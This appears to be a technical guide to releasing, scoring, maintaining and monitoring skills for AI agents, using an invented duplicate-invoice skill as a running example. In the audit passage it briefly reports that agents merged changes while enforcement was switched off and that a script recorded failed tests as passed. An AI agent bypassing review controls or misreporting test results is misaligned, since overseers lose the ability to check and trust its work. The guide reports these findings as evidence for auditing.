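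In the **shadow** stage, the skill is still a candidate because only the test set-up can load it. The agent writes two drafts for each of 200 live tickets, one with the skill and one without. The company needed about 155 such pairs to detect a ten-point gain. In the invented results, the agent gets 140 tickets right with the skill and 120 without it. The skill turns 31 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. The gain is ten points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 16, which gives the company the evidence of improvement that 20 tickets couldn't provide.

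*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), a system for releasing new versions of agents, gives priority to cases like the 11 new failures when deciding whether to promote a version. At the invented company, nine of the 11 are unnecessary questions to a clerk, and in the other two the agent chose the wrong invoice. Across all 200 tickets, the agent with the skill chose the wrong invoice four times, or 2 per cent. The accounts-payable manager accepts this rate for a stage in which a clerk will see every hold first, and admits the skill as provisional. The step in which the agent reopens an invoice to confirm its hold remains untested, because the agent places no holds during shadow running.

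**Assisted.** The company writes down its stop rule before this stage begins. An attempt to make a payment, or a missed change of bank account, stops the release at once. So does a third wrong hold among the 50 tickets, counting those that the clerk refuses. The choice of three is a compromise:

| Stop after | Chance of stopping if 2% of holds are wrong | Chance of stopping if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
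| 2 wrong holds | 26% | 97% |
| 3 wrong holds | 8% | 89% |

These figures assume one hold per ticket. Clerks can check the count after every ticket without changing the odds, because the count can only go up. A success rate, however, rises and falls by chance, so a manager who checked it every day and promoted each skill on its first good day would promote too many bad ones. Lonkar therefore recommends either fixed limits like this one or statistical methods designed for repeated checking. Any clerk at the invented company may stop the release, but only the manager may restart it.

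In the **sampled** stage, a clerk sees only 40 of the 200 tickets. If one hold in fifty is wrong, a sample of that size will contain no wrong holds about 45 per cent of the time. The company therefore also runs a program that compares every hold with the managers' approvals, which catches holds on approved invoices. The clerk looks for mistakes that no program checks for, such as treating two separate purchases as duplicates. Evidence from use later determines whether the skill becomes established.

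**Rollback.** AWS advises companies to name a version known to work and roll back to it, since the previous version may be only an hour old and unproven. It sets a target of under five minutes for the rollback and recommends rehearsing it every quarter. The invented skill has no earlier live version, so rolling it back means running the agent without it.

Removing a skill from the library may not stop agents from using it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks for changes to a user's skills about every ten minutes, which is longer than AWS's target. An agent that has read the instructions also keeps them in its context. In its rehearsal, the invented company therefore withdraws the skill, closes all open sessions and confirms that a new session can't find it.

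Restoring an earlier configuration doesn't reverse what an agent has already done, so the holds remain. The company stamps each hold with the skill's version so that clerks can list all the holds made under that version. At three minutes each, a clerk could review a week's 50 holds in two and a half hours.

### The inventory and the release record

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* (SME means subject-matter expert) calls for every agent to have a named owner and be in one of five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated or decommissioned. Each move between stages has written criteria and required approvals. A registry lists each agent's stage, owner, dependencies and capabilities, and managers review the whole portfolio every quarter. AWS also recommends an emergency switch that revokes an agent's permissions at once.

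AWS wrote this for agents, but most of it suits skills as well. Anthropic recommends a similar registry for skills that also records each skill's purpose, current version, and the date and results of its last evaluation. The owner should be someone who will notice when the work changes, which is why the accounts-payable manager owns the invented skill.

A registry gives the present position, but an outsider checking a release also needs to know how the skill got there. The invented company keeps this record for version 0.3:

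| What an auditor needs to know | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Which files the company released | A checksum of the whole folder |
| Who wrote them | The compiler drafted version 0.1; an accounts-payable analyst edited 0.2 and 0.3 |
| What evidence the approver had | The boundary tests, the 20-ticket comparison and the 200 shadow tickets, with their traces |
| Who made the decision | The accounts-payable manager, with a written reason |
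| Which account entered it | The manager's own, which no agent can use |
| What limits applied | The four stages and the stop rule, dated before the first live ticket |
| What happened | Dates and ticket numbers for each stage, alerts, and any rollback with its reason |

A checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The record lists the decision and the account separately because Manji's startup had only the account.

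A product's built-in log may not record everything an auditor needs. Claude's audit log, for example, shows who shared a skill and with whom, but not what the skill contained. Anthropic recommends keeping the source files in version control, where an auditor can compare them with the version in use.

Manji shows how an auditor can check such records without trusting the software that enforced the rules. For each change, Manji used the platform's records to check whether, before the merge, someone other than the author had approved that exact version and the required test had passed on it. This took roughly a thousand automated requests for 786 changes, so a company could repeat it on a schedule. The check found merges that agents had made while enforcement was switched off, and a script that had recorded failed tests as passed.

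The auditor compares the checksums of three versions of a skill: the one the company tested, the one the manager approved, and the one agents are using. All three should match, and the approval should come before the first live ticket. If either condition fails, the company has released something nobody had approved, even if the registry lists the skill as approved.

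## Monitoring skills in use and the library as a whole

A skill can perform worse in live use than it did in testing, so its owner needs a record of every time an agent could have used it. Someone also has to monitor the whole library, because skills that each work well alone can interfere with each other.

### What to log for each use

The table shows one log entry from the assisted stage of the invented company's release, when a clerk approves every hold.

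| Field | Invented entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill version | 0.3, with the folder's checksum | Results from an old version count towards a new one |
| Model | The model's exact version and its harness | A change of model looks like a fault in the skill |
| Task | Ticket number, type of supplier, amount | Nobody can see that the failures come from one kind of ticket |
| Retrieved | Search returned the skill and the agent opened it | A poor description looks like a poor procedure |
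| Followed | Steps 1 to 4, but not step 5 | The skill gets credit for work the agent did in its own way |
| Outcome | The correct copy is on hold | There is nothing to score |
| Verifier | A named clerk | The agent's own report counts as proof |

"Retrieved" and "followed" need separate fields because agents often ignore what they retrieve. *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao et al., 2026) keeps three counts for each stored procedure: how often search retrieved it, how often the agent used it, and how often those uses succeeded. A separate agent checks each run to decide whether the agent used the procedure. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adapts this scoring for a comparison but counts a use whenever a skill appeared in a prompt. Under that rule, a skill that appeared in 50 prompts would get credit for every one of those tasks that succeeded, even if no agent followed it.

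Failures need the same care. *DRIVE* (2026), which describes agents that operate websites, attributes a failure to an action-performing skill only if the agent invoked the skill and the expected effect did not appear. If search missed the skill because its description didn't match, the steps are not at fault, so the owner of the invented skill would correct only the description.

Chalef and colleagues count the use of a skill as a trial only if the agent followed it at least partly and an independent verifier confirmed success or failure. Abandoned attempts, unknown outcomes and the agent's own reports don't count. This keeps weak evidence out of the scores, but the remaining trials may be unrepresentative. For example, if clerks checked only the tickets that suppliers complained about, nearly every trial would be a failure. They should check a random sample and record complaints separately.

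### Whether the skill caused the success

A success after an agent uses a skill doesn't show that the skill caused it, since the agent might have succeeded anyway. In Zep's experiment, on the office administration tasks, agents that read the skill compiled from the same task passed 62.6 to 83.3 per cent of the time, while agents that read only other skills passed 28.3 to 47.2 per cent. This gap may overstate the skills' benefit because, as Chalef and colleagues point out, the skills came mostly from tasks the teacher model had passed, and those tasks were easier.

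*From Memory to Skills* tries to correct for this by taking the average value of runs linked to a procedure and subtracting the average value of other runs. Once there are three linked runs, it averages them with a weighting that normally favours better runs, but uses a plain average for the others. This probably overstates the procedure's benefit. The paper calls the result a heuristic, not an estimate of causal effect.

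A company can get a better answer by occasionally running the agent without the skill. Suppose the invented company, after full release, withholds the skill on ten randomly chosen tickets a week. A clerk checks those ten and another random ten that the agent handled with the skill. If the skill raises the success rate by ten percentage points, withholding it means about one fewer success a week. Reaching the 356 tickets per group calculated earlier would take about 36 weeks.

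It could instead repeat the paired comparison from the shadow stage, with the agent drafting a second answer without the skill. This may need only about 155 tickets and wouldn't affect any supplier, but comparing drafts still can't test steps that depend on a real action.

Both methods are too slow to serve as an alarm. If success with the skill fell to 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without it, the company would need about 97 tickets per group, or ten weeks of withheld runs, to detect the difference. Small effects also take a long time to measure in research systems. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a skill with a measured utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons.

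A company can get quicker clues by asking a language model to read the failures. In *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a model labels the skill's part in each failed task as helped, hurt, neutral or inapplicable. This labeling took about 4,300 of the 14,500 model calls in a full run of the system, so it is practical but adds noticeably to the workload. It covers only failures, so it can't show whether a skill deserves credit for the successes. It is best used to pick out traces for a person to read.

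### Three scores for the same record

In the invented example, the agent follows the skill on all ten tickets in the first week of the assisted stage, and a clerk confirms nine successes. Published systems would score that record in different ways. In the formulas below, s is the number of verified successes and t is the number of verified uses.

The **smoothed rate** in *From Memory to Skills* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a single result can't produce a score of 0 or 1:

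(s + 1) ÷ (t + 2) = 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83

The **lower Wilson bound** is the bottom of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate, and Zep calls it the trust value. With p = s ÷ t and z = 1.96, it is:

[p + z²/2t − z√(p(1 − p)/t + z²/4t²)] ÷ (1 + z²/t)

For nine successes in ten, this gives (0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267) ÷ 1.384 = 0.60.

Zep's **search weight** starts from a prior, an assumed success rate that applies before anyone has used the skill. The prior is n ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of attempt families that support the skill. One family gives 0.50, two give 0.67 and four give 0.80. A constant, k, sets how many uses the prior is worth:

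(k × n/(n + 1) + s) ÷ (k + t)

The invented skill has two supporting families. Chalef and colleagues do not publish a value for k, so this example uses an assumed value of 5. This gives (5 × 0.67 + 9) ÷ 15 = 0.82. The smoothed rate comes from the same formula, with one supporting family and k set to 2.

| Verified record | Smoothed rate | Lower Wilson bound | Search weight (n = 2, k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
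| No uses yet | 0.50 | None | 0.67 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 36 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Promotion should depend on the Wilson lower bound, because it stays low until there is enough evidence. After three successes in three runs, the smoothed success rate is already 0.80, but the bound is only 0.44. The success rate is 90% at both 9 of 10 and 45 of 50, but the bound rises from 0.60 to 0.79.

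The invented company has reason to be cautious about its good first week. In the shadow stage, the agent got 70 per cent of tickets right with the skill. An agent with that success rate would get nine or more out of ten tickets right about 15 per cent of the time. By the end of the assisted stage, the record is 36 of 50. The smoothed rate has fallen from 0.83 to 0.71, while the bound has fallen only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58.

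The company will mark the skill as established once the bound exceeds 0.60, which was the agent's success rate without the skill in the shadow stage. It compares the two only at the end of each stage, so that one lucky day isn't enough to establish the skill. After the assisted stage, the skill remains provisional. In the sampled stage, clerks check 40 more tickets and find 29 successes. The skill has now succeeded on 65 of 90 tickets and the bound is 0.62, so the manager marks it as established.

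None of these scores reflects how serious a failure is. In the invented assisted stage, 13 of the 14 failures were unnecessary questions to a clerk and one was a wrong hold, but all 14 count equally. The stop rule for dangerous errors must therefore stay separate from the score.

Search rank needs a different measure from the Wilson bound, which would start a new skill at the bottom, where agents would rarely choose it and it might never collect the uses it needs to rise. The search weight gives a new skill a fair starting position and adjusts it after each result. A mistake in ranking matters less than a mistake in promotion, because the agent still reads the descriptions and can choose another skill.

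Zep multiplies the search weight by a score for how well the skill's text matches the request, so a failing skill can still rank first if its description matches closely. If it is the only skill for the job, as in the invented company's library, lowering its weight doesn't change its rank. A company that wants agents to stop using a skill has to suspend it.

### Maturity tiers

Zep has three maturity tiers for skills. A skill is provisional with one supporting attempt family and corroborated with two or more. It becomes established when its trust value reaches a threshold that the customer can set. Only the move to established is good evidence for giving an agent more authority, because it depends on how well the skill works after it is created, rather than on how many tasks produced it.

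*From Memory to Skills* checks a procedure before it becomes a skill. The procedure must have supporting runs, a positive estimated gain and wording that recent evidence does not force the system to rewrite. The smoothed rate then determines the skill's state. Reliable skills are active, and the agent searches them first. Less reliable ones remain probationary or are archived. A user's correction lowers the score and may also narrow when the skill applies, which is sensible because corrections often reveal unrecorded exceptions.

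The weakness of this scheme is that it relies on the smoothed rate. A skill with no record scores 0.50, and one success raises its score to 0.67. For high-stakes work, a company could keep the three states but use the Wilson bound to decide when a skill becomes active.

### How a growing library gets worse

An agent usually gets only the few skills that search returns. If search in the invented company returns three skills, and the library contains three slightly different versions of the duplicate-invoice skill, those versions may take all three places and exclude the credit-note skill that a ticket needs. Distractors, which are skills with a similar description but a different purpose, cause a similar problem. An example is a skill for merging duplicate supplier records.

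Near-duplicates also divide the evidence for a procedure. If three copies each have nine successes in ten uses, each has a Wilson bound of 0.60, while a single skill with 27 successes in 30 uses would have a bound of 0.74. A good procedure can therefore fail to be promoted because its uses are spread across near-copies.

Li reports that choosing from a flat list can become less accurate once a library has tens to hundreds of skills. The effect depends on the agent. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) enlarged a library from 200 to 2,000 skills while raising the share of deliberately degraded ones from 15 to 90 per cent. Success on simulated household tasks fell from 43.4 to 35.9 per cent for an agent that relied on search results, but only from 51.0 to 49.4 per cent for one that asked a language model to rank the skills.

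Models also differ in how many skills they use. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, studied agents that repeatedly try to improve machine-learning code. In the same system, gpt-oss-120b selected between six and seven skills per attempt, GPT-6 Luna one or two, and GPT-6 Sol about one every two attempts. A company's usage figures are therefore likely to change when it changes its model, even if the library is sound.

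### What maintenance achieved in three experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested the maintenance of stored procedures on 180 travel-planning tasks. Their system periodically scores the procedures, removes the lowest-scoring fifth and merges similar ones. The procedures include small specialised agents as well as written skills.

| | With maintenance | Without maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 35.6% | 31.1% |
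| Procedures stored at the end | About 24 | 108 |
| Share of retrieved procedures that the agent used | 0.71 | 0.08 |

The library grew to 4.5 times its original size, and by the end the agent ignored more than nine in ten of the procedures it retrieved. The pass rate changed by only 4.5 points, or eight tasks out of 180, so an operator who watched only that figure could easily have missed the problem.

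Size alone is a poor guide to quality, however. In another test, Qiu and colleagues still maintained the library but drew each procedure from a single task instead of a batch of ten. That library had only 58 procedures, about half as many as the neglected one. Its pass rate was just 18.3 per cent, so poorly drafted procedures did more harm than clutter.

Song and colleagues track five measures of each skill's health: how often agents use it successfully, how many near-copies it has, whether its output fits the skills that follow, how often it fails, and whether it has a check on its results. Fixed rules then merge, repair or retire skills, or add missing checks. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, their full system succeeded on 79.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 71.9 per cent without library maintenance.

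That difference of 7.6 points probably overstates what another company would gain. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, the improvement ranged from 0 to 2.9 points. The results from removing parts of their own system are also hard to interpret. Removing all maintenance lowered the score by 7.6 points, but removing only the adapters, which convert one skill's output into another's input, lowered it by 66. The adapter test must also have disabled something the agent needed for planning. Song and colleagues used an old model, GPT-4o-mini, and graded each plan against one exact sequence of steps.

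Zhang and colleagues use "library drift" to describe a library whose accumulated skills make an agent perform worse than it would with no skills. This differs from drift in a skill's surroundings, which can make a single correct skill wrong. They describe three stages: skills accumulate without anyone testing their value, search starts returning stale or repeated skills, and those skills mislead the agent without producing an error message.

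They tested their remedy on difficult Python exercises over 100 rounds. It retires skills with poor results, limits the library to 50 active skills, and gives the model that writes them a set of guidelines. The pass rate on 40 reserved exercises rose from about 26 per cent to 58 per cent. Several variants show which parts mattered:

| Variant | Change in pass rate | Share of tasks given a skill |
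|---|---|---|
| Full remedy | +32.8 points | 73% |
| Skills written but never given to the agent | +0.2 | 0% |
| Best search match always used, with no option to decline | +7.7 | 98% |
| No writing guidelines | +18.7 | 80% |
| Limit of 100 skills | +31.7 | 75% |
| Retirement after 20 trials instead of 100, with a stricter standard | −1.9 | 19% |

The most useful result for an operator is that the system does better when it can decline every skill. Forcing it to use the best search match lost three-quarters of the gain. Hasty retirement was worse because it left only two active skills. The 1.9-point loss is less than one exercise in 40, so it is weak evidence of active harm, but losing almost 33 points of improvement is hard to dismiss.

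Every variant in the experiment kept some limit on library size, so the experiment does not directly show that unlimited growth causes library drift. Doubling the limit left the average gain almost unchanged but made results vary much more from run to run.

The scoring rule can penalise useful skills. It subtracts failures from successes and divides by the number of trials, so any skill that succeeds less than half the time gets a negative score. On exercises that the model passes 26 per cent of the time unaided, a skill that raised success to 40 per cent would score −0.2 and could be retired. Other companies could avoid this fault by comparing results with and without the skill.

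Maintaining a library also seems to be a separate ability from doing the tasks. In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to add, edit and delete skills, and rewarded it when later tasks went well. An agent using its library succeeded on 61.2 per cent of household tasks, compared with 53.1 per cent when an untrained Qwen3-8B maintained the library and 50.7 per cent when the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so, also untrained. The model that does a company's work best may therefore not be the best one to maintain its library.

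### Merging duplicates without losing their conditions

Merging two skills combines their evidence and frees a place in the search results. In Qiu and colleagues' method, a program first finds pairs of skills of the same type whose descriptions and contexts have an embedding similarity of at least 0.85. An agent then checks whether both skills address the same subtask, have compatible steps, and apply in overlapping situations. It writes a merged version only if the pair passes these checks.

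The agent's questions matter because similarity mostly reflects a text's topic, and one small word can reverse a rule without changing its topic. In the song tasks described earlier, Zep's compiler lost the difference between "and" and "or" in this way. Chalef and colleagues consider this a risk of their design and are still working on it.

The same thing could happen with invoices. A hypothetical second skill covers building contractors, who often send several invoices for the same amount as work progresses, and requires the agent to ask the site manager before placing any hold. Its description and other steps closely resemble those of the general duplicate-invoice skill. If a merge dropped the step of asking the site manager, agents could delay payments the company owes for completed work.

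Before approving a merge, a reviewer should list every condition, exception and stopping rule in both original skills and find each one in the new text, or record why it is gone. The merged skill should also pass the boundary tests for both originals. If the originals give opposite instructions for any case, keeping both and making their descriptions more distinct is safer.

The merged skill should start with no record of its own, because its text is a new candidate for an approver to assess. Qiu and colleagues instead add the counts from the two originals. If one skill had nine successes in ten and the other had 18 in 20, the merged skill would start with 27 in 30, although no agent had ever used the new text.

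The evidence that merging helps is mixed. Song and colleagues' system lost 7.6 points without it. Tam and colleagues found an average improvement of 2.2 per cent from merging and 4.1 per cent from deleting skills that agents had stopped selecting. Zhang and colleagues' agents did slightly better with either of two duplicate filters turned off, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers expect such filters to matter more in larger libraries. Exact copies are the safest to merge first, and Song and colleagues' program finds them by comparing the text of the procedures. Near-copies need a reviewer who knows the work.

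### Warning signs

An operator should compare each figure with its earlier level for the same model, since normal levels differ. A growing library is not necessarily a problem, but growth is more worrying when no removals follow. In *SkillFlow* (2026), large removals did follow bursts of growth, and the system kept 11 of the about 63 skills it created.

A single skill can also become cluttered. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that repeated edits had expanded to 2,930 words and 50 rules, some of which were about particular cells in past spreadsheets. Each edit recorded a real failure, but together they made the skill harder to use.

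| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents follow a falling share of the skills they retrieve | Near-duplicates, distractors or loose descriptions | The searches that return the most unused skills |
| Agents use any skill on far fewer tasks; Zhang and colleagues suggest investigating below 50% | Too many retirements, or a new model | Recent removals and changes of model |
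| Agents use a skill on almost every task | They can't decline a poor match | Tasks that no skill should cover |
| The model that reads failures more often labels a skill as harmful | A fault in that skill, or tasks outside its scope | A sample of the traces, read by a person |
| Results with the skill no longer beat results without it | The model has improved, or the skill has become outdated | Results for each model separately |
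| A skill keeps getting longer | Edits that record single cases | Names, amounts and identifiers in its steps |
| Fewer uses have an independent verifier | Clerks have stopped checking, or a connection has failed | The date of the last verified use |
| Several skills begin to fail on the same day | A change in software that they share | The services and interfaces they depend on |

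## Tracking dependencies and detecting changes in the environment

A skill depends on things outside its text, such as the software an agent operates and the company rules it applies. When one of these changes, a correct skill can become wrong. This may leave no error log, as *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out for skills tied to code repositories, so operators need to know, before anything fails, what each skill depends on.

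Most skills don't come with a list of their dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million public skills collected in June 2026 and found that 36.6 per cent depended on another skill, a software package or an outside service, but only 1.4 per cent had a header field that could declare dependencies. The SKILL.md format doesn't define such a field. Agent Skills offers only an optional "compatibility" note of up to 500 characters and advises that scripts document what they need.

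### What to record and how to pin it

A company can pin many of a skill's dependencies, just as it pins the skill itself. The table brings together the kinds of dependency a business skill can have.

| Dependency | In the invented invoice skill | What to record | How to pin it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Version 3 of the accounting software's invoice interface | Version, fields used and default values | Request that version in every call |
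| Package | None, because the skill has no scripts | Exact version and checksum | Use a lockfile |
| Setting | The rule that decides when two invoices look alike | Its value and who can change it | Keep it under version control |
| Credential | The agent's own account | Account name, permissions and expiry date, but never the password | Nothing to pin; renew it in time |
| Screen layout | None, because the agent doesn't use the screens | Labels and buttons that the steps mention | Rarely possible |
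| Written policy | The payments policy, edition 4 | Edition, date and owner | Not possible; the owner has to report changes |
| Another skill | None | Name, source, version and checksum | Request that exact version |
| Model and harness | The versions used in testing | Both exact versions | Request both, for as long as the supplier offers them |

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages depend on. Jia and colleagues recommend a similar record for reused skills. A name alone doesn't reliably identify a skill, because 59 per cent of the skills they collected shared a name with at least one other, usually with different contents.

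The record should include default values because they can change while a request stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two releases of GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code repositories. When a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If a company tested a skill on 1.4 and later went back to 1.3, an agent could publish confidential code without any error. Both versions made the repository private when the request specified it, so skill authors should write important values into the steps.

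A team can detect some interface changes by comparing published tool descriptions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) sorts such changes into 18 patterns, from reworded descriptions to removed tools. Other changes don't appear in the description. Kim and Kang found that one release of DBHub, a database tool, let a call alter data even in read-only mode, while a later release rejected the same call, although the relevant description was the same.

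A tool can change even when its version is pinned. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, and seven began to give different responses with the same pinned version. A pin fixes only the part that the company controls. The supplier of a hosted service can replace the software behind it while keeping the same address.

Dependency records need to include the model, because a skill that helps one model may harm another. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested web development skills on four models. Across 117 skill-project pairs, a skill's effect on one model was almost unrelated to its effect on any other, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.12. In one pair, a database skill raised Sonnet 4's score by 33 points and lowered the scores of two other models by 22. The records also need to include the harness, because *SkVM*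 (2026) found that results varied about as much between harnesses as between models.

### A dependency graph for the invoice skill

A dependency graph links each dependency to the skills that need it. Suppose the invented company's library now has two more skills. One handles credit notes, and the other writes a weekly report from the notes agents leave for clerks when following the duplicate-invoice skill.

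```
payments policy, edition 4 ------+
ticket form, supplier field -----+
agent's account permissions -----+--> duplicate-invoice 0.3 --> hold-report 1.0
invoice interface, version 3 ----+
        |
        +---------------------------> credit-note 1.2

language model and harness ---------> all three skills
```

An operator can find the skills a change could affect by starting at the changed item and following the graph's arrows. For a new invoice interface, the arrows lead to the duplicate-invoice and credit-note skills, and then to the weekly report, whose owner may not know about the interface. The graph gives the operator a list of skills to examine, but it can't show which have stopped working.

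In larger libraries, most of a skill's dependencies may be indirect. One web design skill in Jia and colleagues' collection listed three other skills and no packages, but through them it depended on 1,754 packages. Their program, SkillDepAnalyzer, builds a dependency graph from a skill's text. On 500 skills that people had labelled, it found 98 per cent of the direct dependencies, and 92 per cent of those it reported were correct. It looks only for skills, packages and services, so someone would still have to add other dependencies, such as a payments policy, by hand.

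A reviewer who checks only the top skill can miss a dangerous change in a skill it depends on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, give the example of a user who authorises a skill to pay one supplier, using a second skill for the bank transfer. The second skill is not pinned to a version, and an update changes the recipient, while the first skill's files and signature remain valid. Their system calculates a single fingerprint from the versions and contents of the first skill and all its direct and indirect dependencies, then recalculates it immediately before the payment. If the fingerprint has changed, the user must authorise the payment again. They tested the system on 40 prepared cases, without live agents or real services.

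The graph can also record permissions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes listing the permissions each version of a skill needs, so that an installer can reject a version that requires excessive permissions.

When a change touches many skills, Song and colleagues use the graph to decide which need attention first. They combine each skill's own risk score with the highest score among the skills it depends on:

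new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest upstream risk

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much risk passes from a skill to the skills that depend on it. If α is 0.5, a report skill with a risk of 0.1 that depends on a skill with a risk of 0.9 gets a score of 0.5. A reviewer would then check the report skill even though it has worked well so far.

### How SkillGuard checks a skill's assumptions

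*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a monitor that checks environment contracts. An environment contract is a checkable assumption about a service, package, interface or setting that a skill needs to work.

The difficulty is that a skill also mentions many things it doesn't need. A version number in an installation command matters, but the same number in a comment usually doesn't. A monitor that raised an alarm about both would soon teach staff to ignore it. SkillGuard therefore decides which mentions matter before it checks whether anything has changed:

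1. Program code searches the skill for mentions of its environment. It uses 15 families of text patterns, including web addresses, package versions and environment variables.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the expected format of a response. It labels each mention "operational" if the skill relies on it and "incidental" if it doesn't.
3. SkillGuard ignores the incidental mentions. It compares the rest with a list of known changes or with live sources, such as package registries and web addresses.
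4. If a check fails, SkillGuard gives the details to a language model, which repairs the skill.

The second step produces a contract record for each mention:

c = (t, r, v, e)

Here t is the type of contract, r is the role (operational or incidental), v is the value to check, and e is the passage in the skill that contains it. SkillGuard describes a known change in a similar way:

d = (t′, o, n, s)

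This record holds the type of change t′, the old value o, the new value n and the source of the information s. SkillGuard reports a violation when match(c, d) is true:

match(c, d) = [r = operational] ∧ compatible(t, t′) ∧ [exact(v̄, ō) ∨ tok₂(v̄, ō) ∨ typed₁(t, v̄, ō)]

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Bars mark values whose capitals, punctuation and separators SkillGuard has standardised. In words, the skill must rely on the value, the two types must be compatible, and the value in the skill must resemble the old value in one of three ways. The two values can be the same or one can contain the other (exact), they can share at least two meaningful words (tok₂), or they can share one word if their types allow it (typed₁).

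Suppose the supplier of the invented accounting software announces that "invoice-api/v4" is replacing "invoice-api/v3", and the skill includes an instruction to use "Invoice API v3". SkillGuard splits the old value into "invoice", "api" and "v3", which also appear in the instruction, so it reports a violation. If the skill mentioned version 3 only in the title of an old training video, the mention should be labelled incidental, and SkillGuard would not report a violation.

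This example works because the company has the supplier's announcement. Without it, SkillGuard would need a live source to check. A private accounting system doesn't appear in any public registry, so the company would have to write that check itself.

### Results on DriftBench and on live skills

Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a benchmark of 880 pairs, each comparing a skill or a value in it before and after a possible change. Drift is present in 281 pairs. A language model proposed 174 of these for 49 programming skills, and the researchers validated them with a second model and registry records. The other 107 came from real registries and changelogs.

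The remaining 599 pairs are negative controls, in which the skill still works. Nothing changes in 49 of them, only the formatting changes in 300, and a value changes harmlessly in 250. People audited 176 of the 880 pairs and corrected details in 14 but reversed no labels.

| Method | Drift found | False-positive rate | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and comparing text | 30% | 0% | The old and new text |
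| Checking every value, without contracts | 30% | 40% | A live environment |
| Scanning package versions | 11% | 10% | A version database |
| Extracting contracts in one pass by a model | 45% | 0% | One model call |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% | Contracts and evidence of changes |
| Simulated trial runs | 100% | 0% | A complete working environment |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. With that many cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or higher if variants of the same 49 skills tend to behave alike. The share of drift it found depended heavily on the model that extracted the contracts. It found 76 per cent with Qwen3.6-Plus, 24 per cent with Qwen3-235B, and between 54 and 62 per cent with three other models. A company should therefore measure the detection rate with its own model and skills.

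The contract-free method's 40 per cent false-positive rate may not be directly comparable with SkillGuard's, because the method seems to have run on a different mix of cases. If it had run on all 880 pairs, it would have raised about 240 false alarms and found about 84 real drifts, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would have been correct. The paper reports that 60 per cent were. Like SkillGuard, two of the simpler methods raised no false alarms, so SkillGuard's clearest advantage over them is that it finds more drift.

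The 76 per cent also comes from a small sample (32 of 42 drifts), and Qwen3.6-Plus had proposed the generated drifts. SkillGuard found all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers, but only 60 to 67 per cent of changes to settings, data formats and login methods. Wrong labels explain some of the misses. When people independently labelled 200 mentions, SkillGuard recognised 83 per cent of the operational ones, and it would never check the other 17 per cent.

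A live study of 49 skills, 22 of which had drifted, is closer to what an operator would face because SkillGuard had no list of known changes. The researchers set the correct answers beforehand.

| | SkillGuard flagged it | SkillGuard did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill had drifted | 12 | 10 |
| The skill was still current | 2 | 25 |

Twelve of SkillGuard's 14 alarms (86 per cent) were correct. A later review counted the other two as real drift as well, but one was only a redirected documentation page, so the original count is safer. SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22 drifted skills. These made up 29 per cent of the 35 skills it did not flag, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a skill still works.

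### Using a failed check to guide repair

For each failed contract, SkillGuard gives a language model the skill, the affected passage, the old and new values if known, and instructions for that type of change. The model writes two versions, and SkillGuard accepts the first that contains the new value and not the old one.

| Information given to the model | Successful repairs | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
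| Only that the skill was out of date | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 |
| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 |
| Feedback on its own attempts | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 |
| SkillGuard's failed contract | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 |

Telling the model what had changed made a large difference. The contract record may add little beyond a plain description, since the difference in repair rates, 78 per cent against 60 per cent, was not statistically significant. The 78 per cent also counts only drift that SkillGuard detected. Of all 42 original drifts, it repaired 25, or 60 per cent.

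SkillGuard detected two of the three authentication changes but successfully repaired none. A new sign-in method often needs different steps, and replacing one value with another doesn't add them. The acceptance test has a similar limit, because a skill can contain the right new value and still fail when an agent follows it. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, SkillGuard detected 8 of 11 drifted skills but repaired only 3, which is a less favorable guide to what a company could expect.

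### Trial runs and recorded calls

A scheduled trial run, also called a canary, gives the agent a test task with a known answer. It can reveal faults that no contract covers. Anthropic recommends rerunning a skill's evaluations periodically for this reason. The perfect score for trial runs in the DriftBench comparison is an upper limit because the simulation assumed a complete working environment. A real trial covers only the situations in its test tasks.

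The results also vary by chance, because an agent fails some tickets even when nothing has changed. Suppose the invented company runs 20 ordinary tickets a week in a test copy of its accounting software. The agent usually solves 70 per cent of them with the skill, and the company investigates if the agent solves ten or fewer.

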